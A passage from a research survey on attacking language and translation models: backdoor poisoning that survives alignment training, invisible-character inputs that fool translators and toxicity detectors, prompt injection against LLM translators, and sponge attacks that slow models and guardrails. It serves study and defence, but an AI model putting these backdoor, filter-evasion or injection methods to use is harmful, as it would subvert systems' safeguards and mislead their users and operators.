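*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a theory of why the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't grow with the corpus. In its simplified model, a network that learns its own features develops a detector for the trigger. If a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned, the trigger strength needed grows as $\pi^{-1/4}$, compared with $\pi^{-1/2}$ for a network with fixed features. When the share falls 10,000-fold, the trigger therefore has to be 10 times as strong rather than 100 times. A larger corpus is less of an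 obstacle as a result, but the trigger must still get stronger as the share falls, so the theory doesn't fully explain why the number stays constant.

### What survives alignment training

Most people use language models that have had further training to make them helpful and safe. Zhang and colleagues tested which planted behaviours survive it. They pre-trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers and trained them to prefer better answers to worse ones, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They gave the poison four different goals:

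| Goal | Trigger needed | Result after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of responses were gibberish |
| Repeat the private prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favour a chosen product or false fact | No | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

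Gibberish probably survived because ordinary alignment data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model never learns to ignore it. Safety training directly opposes the third goal because it trains models to refuse harmful requests. Although that attack failed, the trigger still often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were too weak to learn a complicated harmful answer.

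When Zhang and colleagues reduced the poison for the gibberish attack, it still clearly survived at 0.001% of the data, or 1 million tokens, but not at a tenth of that. The two pretraining studies are consistent, since the 250 documents that worked for Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens and the 100 that failed contained about 168,000. Zhang and colleagues trained every model size on the same amount of text, so their experiments alone couldn't have shown that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the data.

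The language-switching backdoor was easier to remove. Souly and colleagues simulated alignment by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and longer training almost eliminated it from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But this training targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't suspect that behaviour might not include it.

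More complicated behaviours can survive too. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) used 0.1% poison to plant one in models that write computer commands. It survived fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and success rose with model size. Documents that declared the behaviour worked much better as poison than documents that demonstrated it.

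### Why a common trigger is expensive in translation

A gibberish backdoor would ruin a translator for everybody only if its trigger were common in the text people translate. But common words also have the most correct translations in the training data. The 250-document result comes from a trigger that had none, so it may not apply to common words.

The production-scale attack by Xu and colleagues illustrates the difference. It needed 2,048 poison instances against 6,356 clean ones to succeed about half the time. A word that occurs in 1% of 30 million sentence pairs has 300,000 clean instances. If the same ratio held, an attacker targeting that word would need nearly 100,000 poisoned pairs and would spoil only about 0.5% of ordinary sentences. The ratio might differ for gibberish, which is simpler to learn than a convincing mistranslation.

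An attack that uses a rare trigger would take much less effort, and it could still make a translator useless for particular documents, such as a publisher's own pages. Li, Hu and Luo have shown something similar with symbols that cut a translation short. A translator built on a poisoned language model might also inherit a backdoor that makes it produce gibberish. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the planted mistranslations that Xu and colleagues tested, but their fine-tuning data contained correct translations of the trigger. Fine-tuning data would have no correct translations of a meaningless string, and nobody appears to have tested whether a backdoor triggered by one would survive fine-tuning.

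## Altered inputs that produce wrong outputs

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data can still alter the text that the finished model receives. With a classifier, it is fairly easy to tell whether this has worked. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) counts an attack on a classifier $F$ as successful if the altered text $\tilde{x}$ gets a different label from the original $x$,

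$$F(x)\neq F(\tilde{x}),$$

and people don't easily notice the change. The correct label has to stay the same too, but that leaves the attacker a lot of freedom. A hostile film review is still negative after someone has swapped several words or changed what it says about the plot.

Translation leaves much less room, because the correct output depends on everything in the source sentence. If the source changes in meaning, the translation ought to change as well, so a different output doesn't prove that the translator made a mistake. Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023), in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, therefore require a change that preserves meaning in the source language and destroys it in the target language. Their attack looks for a sentence $x'$ that solves

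$$\min_{x'}\; -L(x',y)+\alpha\,L_{\text{sim}}(x,x').$$

Here $y$ is the correct translation of the original sentence, and $L(x',y)$ is the translator's loss on it, which the attacker wants to raise. The second term is lower when a language model represents the words of the two sentences similarly, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The method gives each position a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and adjusts the probabilities gradually. It then draws 100 sentences from these distributions and keeps the one with the worst translation.

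An attack with full access to the parameters of two open translation models was tested on translation from English into French and German. It cut BLEU by more than half for 65% to 73% of the sentences while changing only 9% to 13% of the tokens. In the published example, it changed "working group" to "working Players", and the translator left the whole name of the group in English. Leaving the name untranslated was an error, but the attack had also changed the sentence's meaning, so even a perfect translation would have scored lower against the original reference. Changes like this occurred even though the automatic similarity score averaged at least 0.85, so some of the drop in BLEU probably isn't due to translation error.

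### Four ways to change text invisibly

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) alter input text in ways that people can't see. The altered sentence looks the same as the original, so the original's correct translation is still correct. The same method works on classifiers, which makes the paper one of the few direct comparisons between translation and classification.

Computers store text as a sequence of numbers, nearly always following the Unicode standard, which in 2021 covered 143,859 characters. Software that displays text converts the numbers to shapes and obeys special control characters. A model's tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, works on the stored sequence instead. Two texts can therefore look identical on a screen and still reach the model as different tokens. Boucher and colleagues exploit the gap in four ways:

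- **Invisible characters** are the kind that Chen and colleagues used as backdoor triggers. Between words, they usually become a marker for unknown text. Inside a word, they can also split it into shorter words.
- **Look-alike characters**, or homoglyphs, are different characters with nearly the same shape, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a". A word that contains one becomes a rare token or an unknown one.
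- **Reordering** relies on control characters meant for documents that mix scripts such as Arabic and English. They make the screen show characters in a different order from the stored one, which is the order the model receives.
- **Deletion** adds a character followed by a backspace. The screen shows neither, but the model receives both.

The paper's example shows how a few invisible characters can degrade a translation. An English-to-French model translated "And I think about my father" perfectly, scoring 100 BLEU. One invisible character inside "about" lowered the score to 19.3, and the French contained "bout" ("end"), apparently because the tokeniser had split off the word's last four letters. With two characters, one of them between "fat" and "her", the score was 12.4 and "father" was translated as a phrase for body fat. With three, the score was 1.9 and the output was an unrelated sentence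 about people's souls.

The four methods differ in practicality. Invisible and look-alike characters depend on the reader's font. Most systems don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker who uses deletion generally has to send the stored text straight to the model. Deletions also left visible traces in most web browsers (Boucher, 2024, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*).

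Criminals used some of these tricks before researchers studied them. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 invisible characters that could mislead text models. It also describes a 2018 phishing campaign that hid such characters in malicious links to get past Microsoft's email protection.

### Searching without seeing inside the model

Boucher and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the model without limit but can't inspect it. They search for effective changes with differential evolution, a method that needs no gradients. Each candidate is a list of numbers that specifies which changes to make and where. The search starts with 32 random candidates and builds new ones from three existing candidates $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$:

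$$\hat{p}=p_a+w\,(p_b-p_c),$$

where $w$ sets the size of the step. It mixes some of these new numbers into a current candidate and keeps the result if it scores at least as well. After at most ten rounds, the best candidate wins.

The score depends on what the attacker wants. Let $f$ be the model, $x_p$ the text $x$ after the changes in $p$, and $d$ the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. The search maximises $d(f(x),f(x_p))$ to cause any error, minimises $d(t,f(x_p))$ to force a chosen output $t$, or maximises the running time to slow the model down. If a classifier returns its probabilities, the search can also use those.

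An attack took an average of 432 seconds per sentence for translation and 18 seconds for toxicity detection. Boucher's later account suggests that attackers often wouldn't need to search for a change that works. When the researchers made examples by hand, the first or second random change tended to work, especially on classifiers, which have few possible outputs.

Boucher and colleagues use "integrity" for any change in a model's output and "availability" only for changes in its running time. Many of their integrity attacks therefore only garble the attacker's own text, which can be useful to the attacker. In one of their scenarios, a government incites violence in a language that a social media company's staff don't speak, and garbling the text defeats both the company's translator and its toxicity detector.

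### What a few changes did to translators and classifiers

The researchers tested up to five changes per text on five tasks. They conclude that one change can significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and that three can make most models useless. A single change caused a significant drop in performance on textual entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

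The table gives the best results for four classifiers with five changes. Named-entity recognition means labelling the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

| Task | Attacker's aim | Best result | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (IBM) | Get toxic text past the detector | Performance fell by up to 75% | No effect |
| Entailment (RoBERTa) | A chosen label out of three | 80.0% success | Effective |
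| Named entities (BERT) | A chosen label on at least one token | 90.2% success | No effect |
| Sentiment (DistilBERT) | A chosen emotion out of six | 79.2% success | No effect |

These success rates are slightly inflated because the target labels included the one the model would have given anyway. Without those cases, the rates are still at least 70% for entailment and 75% for sentiment. The named-entity figure uses a looser standard than the others, since one wrongly labelled token anywhere in the sentence counted as a success.

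In one example, IBM's detector rated "You are a coward and a fool" 96.8% likely to be toxic, and five deletions reduced that to 8.2%. In another, the entailment model classified "Oh, what a fool I feel!" as contradicting "I am beyond proud" with 99.8% confidence, and invisible characters cut that to 0.3%. Hiding the entailment model's probabilities hardly helped, because attackers who saw only its final label still succeeded 79.6% of the time.

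Boucher and colleagues attacked 500 sentences on an open English-to-French translation model from Facebook. All four methods lowered BLEU, but the researchers didn't measure how often an attacker could force a chosen translation. They did find that this is easy with numbers. In one example, the sentence on the screen asks the reader to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits are 4321 and a control character reverses them for display. The French translation gives the account as 4321. Boucher explains that models often discard a lone control character as unknown, and that digits still make sense in any order. Most words don't make sense with their letters reversed, so the trick mainly threatens numbers.

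Commercial services were vulnerable too. In 2021, Google Translate turned "paypal" into the Russian word for "father" when one "a" was Cyrillic. The researchers also lowered the BLEU scores of Google's and Microsoft's translators, and sentences designed to attack one service also worsened the other's translations. Because of the cost, they used only 20 sentences, enough to show that the weakness existed but not how common it was. Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, was also vulnerable in a test on 50 toxic sentences.

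Invisible characters had no effect on three of the classifiers, probably because their tokenisers ignored them. A model's vulnerability to this attack therefore seems to depend more on how it prepares text than on whether it translates or classifies. Removing such characters, or converting the text to an image and reading it back, can eliminate much of the danger before the text reaches the model.

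The attacker can make more than five changes, since fifty would be just as invisible. With ten changes, the method fooled the entailment model about as often as five older attacks that make visible changes. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) reused the method against fact-checking systems and found that it often altered the words that mattered most to a claim, such as names and main verbs. These changes also disrupted the systems' later search for evidence.

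### Slower translations from the same method

Boucher and colleagues made the English-to-French model at least twice as slow when they set the search to maximise running time. Reordering slowed it most, probably in part because each reordering adds ten characters to the input, while the other methods add at most two. Damaged input can also produce very long output. With five invisible characters added, the model translated the sentence about the father as "Et" repeated dozens of times, and the decoder has to compute every repetition. Earlier sponge inputs, which inserted Chinese characters into Russian text, caused longer delays but were visible to readers.

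### Copying a commercial translator to attack it

Finding a harmful input by trial and error takes many queries per sentence. Attackers can instead copy a translator once and design attacks on the copy, whose parameters they can inspect. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, sent about 4.5 million English sentences to each of three commercial services and trained a new model on each service's German translations. The copies scored within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on news text. The researchers estimated that the data for a copy could cost as little as $10. They also copied Google's Nepali-to-English translator. Their copy scored 22.0 BLEU, compared with 22.1 for Google's and 15.1 for the best public system.

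The gradient search used to choose which words to change is much like the one in the concealed poisoning of "James Bond". It is simpler here because the model has finished training, so the attacker doesn't have to predict how it will learn.

In the main test, the attacker tried to turn one German word into its opposite. Accidental errors like this have caused harm. Facebook once translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", which led to an arrest, and Google was criticised for translating "sad" as "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

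| Service | Worked on the copy | Of those, worked on the service | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |

Most attempts failed on the real service, but an attacker can test many and publish only the ones that work. Attacks designed on the copy worked on Google about twice as often as attacks designed on a model trained on ordinary public data.

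In one example, a person calls for help because it is over 100°F. Changing the figure to 102°F made Google's German translation give the temperature as 22°C, which is typical of a pleasant spring day. The change alters the meaning slightly, but 22°C is clearly a wrong translation of 102°F. In another example, Google translated garbled English as a German threat to bomb the country.

Other attacks used a fixed phrase that worked on almost any sentence. Repeating one German word seven times at the end of the input made Systran's translations nearly unrelated to those of the unaltered input, with a BLEU score of 5.46 between the two. Adding seven random tokens instead gave a score of about 60, so the choice of word mattered. A different phrase made Bing leave out the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 sentences. All of these attacks worked in April 2020, and the researchers reported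 them to the three companies.

### Hiding a sentence from the translator

The phrase that made Bing drop text was a jumble of unrelated words, so anyone who could read the source language would have noticed it. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, do the same with a single added word that fits the text. The attacker has a harmless sentence $x$, whose translation is $y$, and a sentence $t$ to hide. The attack looks for a word $\omega$ to put between them:

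$$\min_{\omega}\; L(x\,\|\,\omega\,\|\,t,\;y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{LM}}(x\,\|\,\omega\,\|\,t)<\beta,$$

where $\|$ means joining texts together. The first part makes the translator likely to output the translation of $x$ alone. The second uses a language model's loss to keep the whole text reading naturally. In practice, the method finds the 20 words closest to the one the gradient suggests, and picks the one that reads best.

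The attack succeeded in more than half of cases on open English-to-French and English-to-German models, and it produced much more natural text than the older method. The hidden sentences included "I planted the bomb" and "the revolution will begin at 6pm". One example, which added only the word "this", also worked on DeepL, a commercial translator.

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the translation ended up within five token edits of $y$. That limit is rather loose for their shortest hidden sentence, "it's all fake", because five edits could be enough to replace its entire translation. But the translations also had nearly perfect BLEU scores against $y$, so the attacks probably didn't often count as successful with a translation that different.

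Unlike the truncation attack by Li, Hu and Luo, this one needs no poisoned training data. But the attacker has to find a new word for each pair of sentences and needs access to the model's parameters.

An altered input can also make a translation system leave out part of the text and still produce a fluent, accurate sentence. A reader who doesn't know the source language has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Classifiers don't fail this way because they always give a label, so an attacker can only make them give the wrong one.

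### Instructions hidden in the text

Translators built on large language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike older translators. The model receives the developer's instruction to translate and the text to be translated as one sequence of tokens, so if the text contains instructions, the model may follow those instead. The attacker can write them in plain language and needs no gradients or unusual characters.

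*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) tested the systems in the 2024 WMT competition, using questions as the source texts. The attacks were meant to make each system answer the question instead of translating it. The simplest put an instruction not to translate before the question. Another put a finished translation of a different sentence before the question, so that the system might treat its job as done. Other versions added an example of a question with its answer, or wrapped everything in JSON, a common data format.

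The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify each output as a translation, an answer or something else. They also checked whether each one ended in a question mark, as a translated question should.

| Type of system | Judged an answer, no attack | Judged an answer, direct instruction | Ended in a question mark, direct instruction | Judged an answer, fake translation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
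| General language models | 6% | 46% | 62% | 39% |
| Language models fine-tuned to translate | 6% | 26% | 95% | 31% |
| Commercial online translators | 7% | 14% | 94% | 32% |
| Other and unknown designs | 6% | 22% | 72% | 30% |

The two measures are hard to reconcile. If 95% of the fine-tuned models' outputs ended in a question mark, 26% are unlikely to have been answers. The judge probably counted too many, since it also found answers where there had been no attack, and in 30% of outputs from a group made up largely of older designs not trained to answer questions. For general language models, however, both measures indicate a serious weakness, since 38% of their outputs had lost the question mark and the judge classified 46% as answers.

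Fine-tuning on translation therefore seems to protect a model against direct instructions, probably because it trains the model to treat whatever it receives, including instructions, as text to translate. The JSON versions produced fewer answers from every type of system, at most 22%.

On the Czech-to-Ukrainian and Japanese-to-Chinese tasks, general models were 23 percentage points less likely to follow the direct instruction when it was written in English than when it was written in the source language. An earlier study by the same two researchers found that translation systems were easier to trick when the source language was English, so the effect of language may depend on the systems and the task.

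Systems that translated better tended to be slightly more resistant to injection, but translation quality accounted for only 14% of the variation in resistance between systems. A good translation score is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe from this attack.

These results are for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer models replaced long ago, so the success rates can't be applied to current translators. The results on invisible changes are even older. Boucher and colleagues expected their attacks to work in principle on any text model without specific defences, and displayed text can still differ from stored text. But many newer tokenisers can represent every possible character, so an unusual character no longer has to be replaced with an "unknown" marker. A stronger model may also work out a damaged word from its context. Neither set of experiments can show how much these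 newer tokenisers and stronger models help with noisy or altered text.

Companies can also defend against one trick and miss another. When Boucher later tested Google's search engine, ordinary queries returned nearly all the indexed pages whose text contained either of two kinds of invisible character, but none of the pages that used a third kind of invisible character, look-alike letters, or reversed text.

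## Attacks that make models slow or costly to run

Some attackers want to slow a model down, whatever it outputs. The invisible changes that Boucher and colleagues made to text at least doubled a translation model's running time. Attacks designed to slow models down have increased a translation model's running time more than thirtyfold by replacing a single token.

### Why long outputs are expensive

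A translator's encoder processes the source sentence once, but its decoder runs once for every output token. It stops when it produces an end marker, a special token that means the translation is complete, or when it reaches a limit set by the developer. For an output of $T$ tokens, the cost is roughly

$$C(T)=E+aT+b\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

where $E$ is the cost of encoding, $a$ is the fixed cost of a decoder step, and the last term is the extra work of looking back at the tokens already written.

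Suppose a normal translation has 20 tokens, and an attack keeps the decoder running to a limit of 500. The decoder then runs 25 times as many steps. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, decoding takes 5 seconds instead of 0.2. The last term grows almost 600-fold, but it is usually a small part of the total for outputs this short, so 25 is a fair estimate of the slowdown.

An ordinary text classifier runs once and outputs a label, so the computation it needs depends mainly on how many tokens it receives. An attacker can raise that number without making the text longer. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Athazagoraphobia", a 16-letter word that a common tokeniser splits into four tokens. One typing error raises the count to seven, and a 16-character string that alternates letters and slashes becomes 16 tokens. This attack can add much less computation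 than one that keeps a decoder generating output.

Some classifiers save time by using an early layer's prediction when its confidence is already high. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that prevents these early exits and slows BERT-type classifiers by up to five times.

### Breeding sponge inputs

Shumailov and colleagues searched for sponge inputs with a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random texts and measures how much time or energy the model uses to process each one. It keeps the 10% that use the most, joins the beginning of one to the end of another, changes some words at random, and repeats. An attacker who can only time the model's responses can run this search. An attacker who has the model's parameters can instead estimate the number of operations each text requires.

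The table shows how much energy a graphics processor used under attacks with full access to the model, as a multiple of the energy it used for natural text of the same size. RoBERTa performed the first three tasks.

| Task | Random text, size 15 | Sponge input, size 15 | Sponge input, size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Textual entailment | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
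| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 3.2 | 8.9 | 26.6 |
| English to French | 2.7 | 4.3 | – |
| English to German, 2016 data | 1.6 | 27.8 | – |
| English to German, 2018 data | 1.4 | 30.8 | – |
| English to Russian | 2.8 | 26.4 | – |

The paper's headline factor of 30 therefore fits three of the four translators, but not the two ordinary classification tasks, where running time never rose by more than 30%. The paper gives no reason why the pronoun task is an exception. One possible reason is that the system scores each candidate noun separately, so a strange input gives it more candidates to score. On image classifiers, which nearly always receive inputs of a fixed size, sponge inputs raised energy use by only 1% to 3%.

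Sponge inputs lost most of their effect on models other than the one they were made for. A set designed for one English-to-German translator raised that model's energy use to 41 times the normal level, but raised it to only 1.8 to 2.8 times normal on three others.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's commercial Azure translator, without knowing how it worked. They limited each input to 50 characters and ran the search four times. Every run found inputs that took far longer than natural text, up to 6 seconds compared with an average of 1 millisecond. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

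That factor of 6,000 is far larger than any the researchers measured on their own machines. They suspected Azure stored recent translations and returned them almost instantly. If that lowered the 1-millisecond average, the factor overstates the extra computation, although six seconds is still a long time to translate 50 characters. The researchers sent only one text at a time, so the test doesn't show whether other customers' translations would have slowed down.

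Their experiments took about 200,000 queries. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) points out that searches of this kind also slow down as they succeed, because the target takes longer to respond to each better candidate.

### Delaying the end marker

Random changes to a sentence can make a translation model produce a very long output. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) replaced random words in 100 German sentences, and the translation of one six-token sentence grew to 312 tokens. When they changed 30% of the words, only 79 of a million translations exceeded 100 tokens. A search guided by the model's gradients was much better at producing long outputs if it could replace every word. The long outputs often ended by repeating one or a few words.

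Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *NMTSloth*, showed that one small edit is often enough. Let $o_i$ be the token that the translator currently outputs at step $i$, and let $p_i(\cdot)$ be the probability it gives to a token at that step. Their method tries to lower

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(p_i(\text{end})+p_i(o_i)\big),$$

where $n$ is the length of the current output. The first term makes the end marker less likely. The second pushes the translator away from its present translation, because the tokens it has already produced affect when it stops.

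The method uses gradients to find the input token with the most influence on $f$. It then tries inserting a character into that token, replacing the token, or swapping in another word that keeps the sentence's grammatical structure. It runs the translator on each candidate and keeps the one that produces the longest output. The table shows the average increase in running time on an ordinary processor after one edit.

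| Translator | Output limit, in tokens | Inserted character | Replaced token | Grammatical swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 765% | 3,154% | 147% |
| Google T5 | 200 | 191% | 352% | 86% |
| AllenAI | 200 | 27% | 49% | 86% |

Helsinki-NLP is probably more vulnerable partly because its higher limit lets its decoder run for longer. On a Samsung phone, 300 translations of a sentence with one stray character used 30% of the battery, while 300 translations of the original sentence used less than 1%.

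Developers often set limits loose enough to permit this attack. Chen, Song and colleagues examined 1,455 public translation models on Hugging Face and found that 1,370 capped output at between 500 and 600 tokens. None of the configuration files they collected set a time limit. A later version of the method, *LLMEffiChecker* by Feng, Han and colleagues (2022), also attacks large language models. According to Gu and colleagues, changing one character or token increased those models' response times by an average of 325% to 3,244%.

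### Slowness planted in training

An attacker can also build the slowness into the model. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, did this to image classifiers. They exploited specialised chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. The attacker trains the model to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(x,y;\theta)-\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in P}E(x;\theta),$$

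where $P$ is a small part of the training set $D$, $E$ estimates how many of the model's neurons are not zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attack. The loss keeps the answers accurate while the second term leaves the chip with fewer zeros to skip. Every ordinary input then costs more to process.

This attack needs more access than publishing poisoned text, because the attacker has to interfere with the training process, as a dishonest contractor could. Gu and colleagues report that controlling 5% to 15% of the training updates raised energy use by up to 57% in a chip simulator and changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. They note that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip zeros this way. The result is therefore weak evidence about text classifiers, especially those that run on such hardware.

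The evidence that poisoning can make a model write without end comes from work on text models. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first simply asked seven language models for long outputs, such as a word repeated 16,000 times. The models refused or stopped early, and none averaged more than 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that models rarely write much more than the longest response in their fine-tuning data.

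They then fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service on ten examples, one of which contained a response that repeated itself up to the model's limit. This cost less than a dollar. Requests to repeat something now produced 16,384 tokens, the maximum, compared with 489 after fine-tuning on ten clean examples. The quality and length of ordinary answers barely changed. But one in ten is a high proportion of poisoned examples, and a single poisoned example that asked for a long article or program didn't have this effect. The attack also requires the victim to use a model that the attacker has fine-tuned, or to fine-tune one on the attacker's data.

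In open models, Gao and colleagues used a trigger phrase and poisoned 1% of the data. Removing the end marker from ordinary responses had little effect on three of the four models. When the poisoned responses also followed a simple pattern, such as repetition or counting, the trigger produced outputs of roughly 3,000 to 10,000 tokens on average. An attacker who also controls the training method can add a penalty for the end marker,

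$$\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(\text{end}),$$

summed over all $K$ positions in a poisoned response. With this penalty, average output after the trigger rose to between 13,658 and 16,384 tokens. The models answered normally without the trigger, just as models with a gibberish backdoor do. The difference is that an attacker can type this trigger to harm other people, because a long output occupies a machine that they may be waiting to use. These experiments tested chat models and software agents, not translators.

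### Reasoning models and classifiers that write

An attacker can also lengthen the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. Gu and colleagues describe one such attack, ReasoningBomb. Its prompts made these models produce an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries did. The publicised factor of 287 is the ratio of the output's length to that of the attacker's short prompt, so it doesn't measure a slowdown.

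OverThink, another attack in the survey, hides decoy puzzles in public web content. A model that reads the page works through the puzzle before it answers the user, and can use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens. The answer is still correct in context, so a quality check would not detect the attack. A puzzle in the source text might also make a translator built on a reasoning model use extra tokens.

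Classifiers lose their natural protection if they reason before choosing a label. Many services use a language model as a guardrail to judge whether text is safe. The survey describes an attack that makes guardrails produce long chains of reasoning, multiplying their tokens by 13 to 63 and their response time by up to 148. One poisoned document could delay several agents that shared the same guardrail. Whether a classifier needs less computation than a translator therefore depends on how the classifier works, even though its final label can be one word long whether or not it reasons first.

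Attacks that delay the end marker also tend to lose their effect as the output grows. Newer prompts instead make the model repeat itself. Gu and colleagues report that one such method reached over 90% of the output limit, compared with about 20% for methods that delay the end marker. When an attack reaches the limit, its slowdown factor depends largely on the limit the developer chose and the length of a normal answer.

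### When a slow model becomes a failed service

A large slowdown in one component may hardly matter to the whole service. If translation takes a share $s$ of the total response time and an attack makes it $k$ times slower, the total time is multiplied by

$$1-s+sk.$$

With $k=25$ and $s=0.2$, the response takes 5.8 times as long. That delay might ruin a live conversation but go unnoticed in an overnight batch of documents.

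How much an attack affects other users depends on the service's spare capacity. Suppose ordinary requests take 0.2 seconds, attack requests take 5 seconds, and 1% of all requests are attacks. The average request then takes 0.248 seconds, 24% longer than without the attack. This raises the load on a server that was busy 50% of the time to 62%, which is well within its capacity. If the server was already busy 90% of the time, the load rises to 112% of its capacity, and its queue grows until someone intervenes.

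Gu and colleagues measured this effect, though on images rather than text. Small devices handled the images they could classify with high confidence and sent the rest to a shared cloud model. Altered images roughly doubled the load on the cloud without any additional requests. In a simulated queue already near capacity, the slowest 1% of innocent users' requests took about ten times as long as before.

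Long outputs may also be a poor way to overload a modern language-model server, which processes many requests together. In one study in the survey, lengthening outputs did less harm than filling the memory the server uses to track unfinished requests. Filling that memory multiplied the wait for the first token of a response by 20 to 280. The effect of an attack also depends on what the service does when it runs out of time. It might return an error, switch to a smaller model or let the queue grow.

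### Length limits, timeouts and work budgets

The simplest defence is a lower limit on output length, but it can cut off legitimate translations. Chen, Song and colleagues consider it impractical. In their measurements of translated United Nations documents, a limit of 42 tokens would cut off about half of the translations from Chinese into Russian. But their figures make a moderate limit look more reasonable. The longest translation for that language pair was 180 tokens, so a limit of 200 would have cut off none of them and reduced the worst-case output length by 60% compared with a limit of 500. However, the corpus consists of sentence-length pieces, and people also translate whole paragraphs, which can exceed 200 tokens.

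A limit can also depend on the length of the source. In the same documents, no English translation was more than three times as long as its French source, so a 20-token French sentence would need a limit of only 60. From Chinese into Russian, the highest ratio was 13.75, so a source of the same length would need a limit of 275. A single ratio for all language pairs would either cut off some users' translations or let an attacker force outputs much longer than some pairs need.

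A timeout limits the damage even when generating the output isn't the step that takes the most computation. The right value depends on the hardware, which may be why the public models didn't set one. Timeouts can also harm innocent users during an attack, because queueing time may count toward the limit. Shumailov and colleagues suggest measuring how much time or energy natural inputs need before a model is released, then stopping any request that exceeds a threshold. The rare legitimate input that needs more would get an error message.

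Gu and colleagues propose a more general version called a work budget, which caps the amount of work that enters a compute-heavy stage. Capping the stage's output is not enough, because a service that generates 16,000 tokens and shows the user the first 500 has still computed all 16,000. A text service would therefore need to count input tokens instead of characters, count any hidden reasoning toward the budget, and stop the decoder when the budget runs out. It would also need to limit each customer's total computation, since ordinary request limits don't stop an attacker who makes every request compute-heavy.

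A detector could be more selective than a fixed budget. Chen, Song and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise attack inputs from the encoder's output, before decoding begins. It was at least 87% accurate in every test and nearly perfect in most, and it added less than 1% overhead. But they trained and tested it on inputs from the same attack, so it might miss others.

Demand for longer answers works against all these limits. Gao and colleagues point out that OpenAI raised its maximum output from 4,096 tokens in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16,384 in GPT-4o. The increase lets honest users ask for longer documents, but it also quadruples the tokens an attacker can force from one request.

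## Defences and what they cost

A developer can remove poisoned examples before training, limit what a model learns from any one example, or clean the text given to a trained model. Each of these methods loses data, reduces accuracy or adds computing time. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) concluded that none of the defences it reviewed worked against every attack on every task, and that most applied only to text classification. Translation is harder to defend, partly because a poisoned translation can be correct except for one word.

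### Choosing and checking the data

Wallace and colleagues argue for data provenance, which means recording where a dataset came from and what might be wrong with it. With such records, a developer can exclude sources that anybody can edit, or delete everything from a source that proves hostile. Both measures leave less data for training. ParaCrawl's crawled sentence pairs raised a German-to-English translator's score by almost three BLEU points, a gain that a developer who refused crawled text would lose. Koh and colleagues note that a developer with enough trusted data could train on nothing else, but that such data may be expensive or impossible to collect. Attackers may also get correctly labelled poison past the people who vet the data.

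If the developer keeps untrusted data, they can search it for poison. Wallace and colleagues tried this on their own concealed attack, in which 50 poison examples that never mention James Bond make a classifier rate text about him more positively. They used GPT-2, a small language model, to rank the 6,970 complete sentences in the training set by perplexity, with the least probable first. Reading the top 622 would have uncovered 18 of the 50 poison examples, compared with four or five in a random 622, so the ranking helps, but most of the poison would remain. Many harmless reviews also rank high because critics write complicated sentences.

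Wallace and colleagues got better results by ranking training examples by their embedding distance from the nearest misclassified test sentence that contained the trigger. They found 42 of the 50 poisoned examples after inspecting 1,555. This method only helps developers clean up after an attack, because they must already know the trigger and have examples of the error. It also scales badly, since 1,555 short sentences take a few hours to read, but the same share of a corpus of 30 million sentence pairs is more than 6 million pairs.

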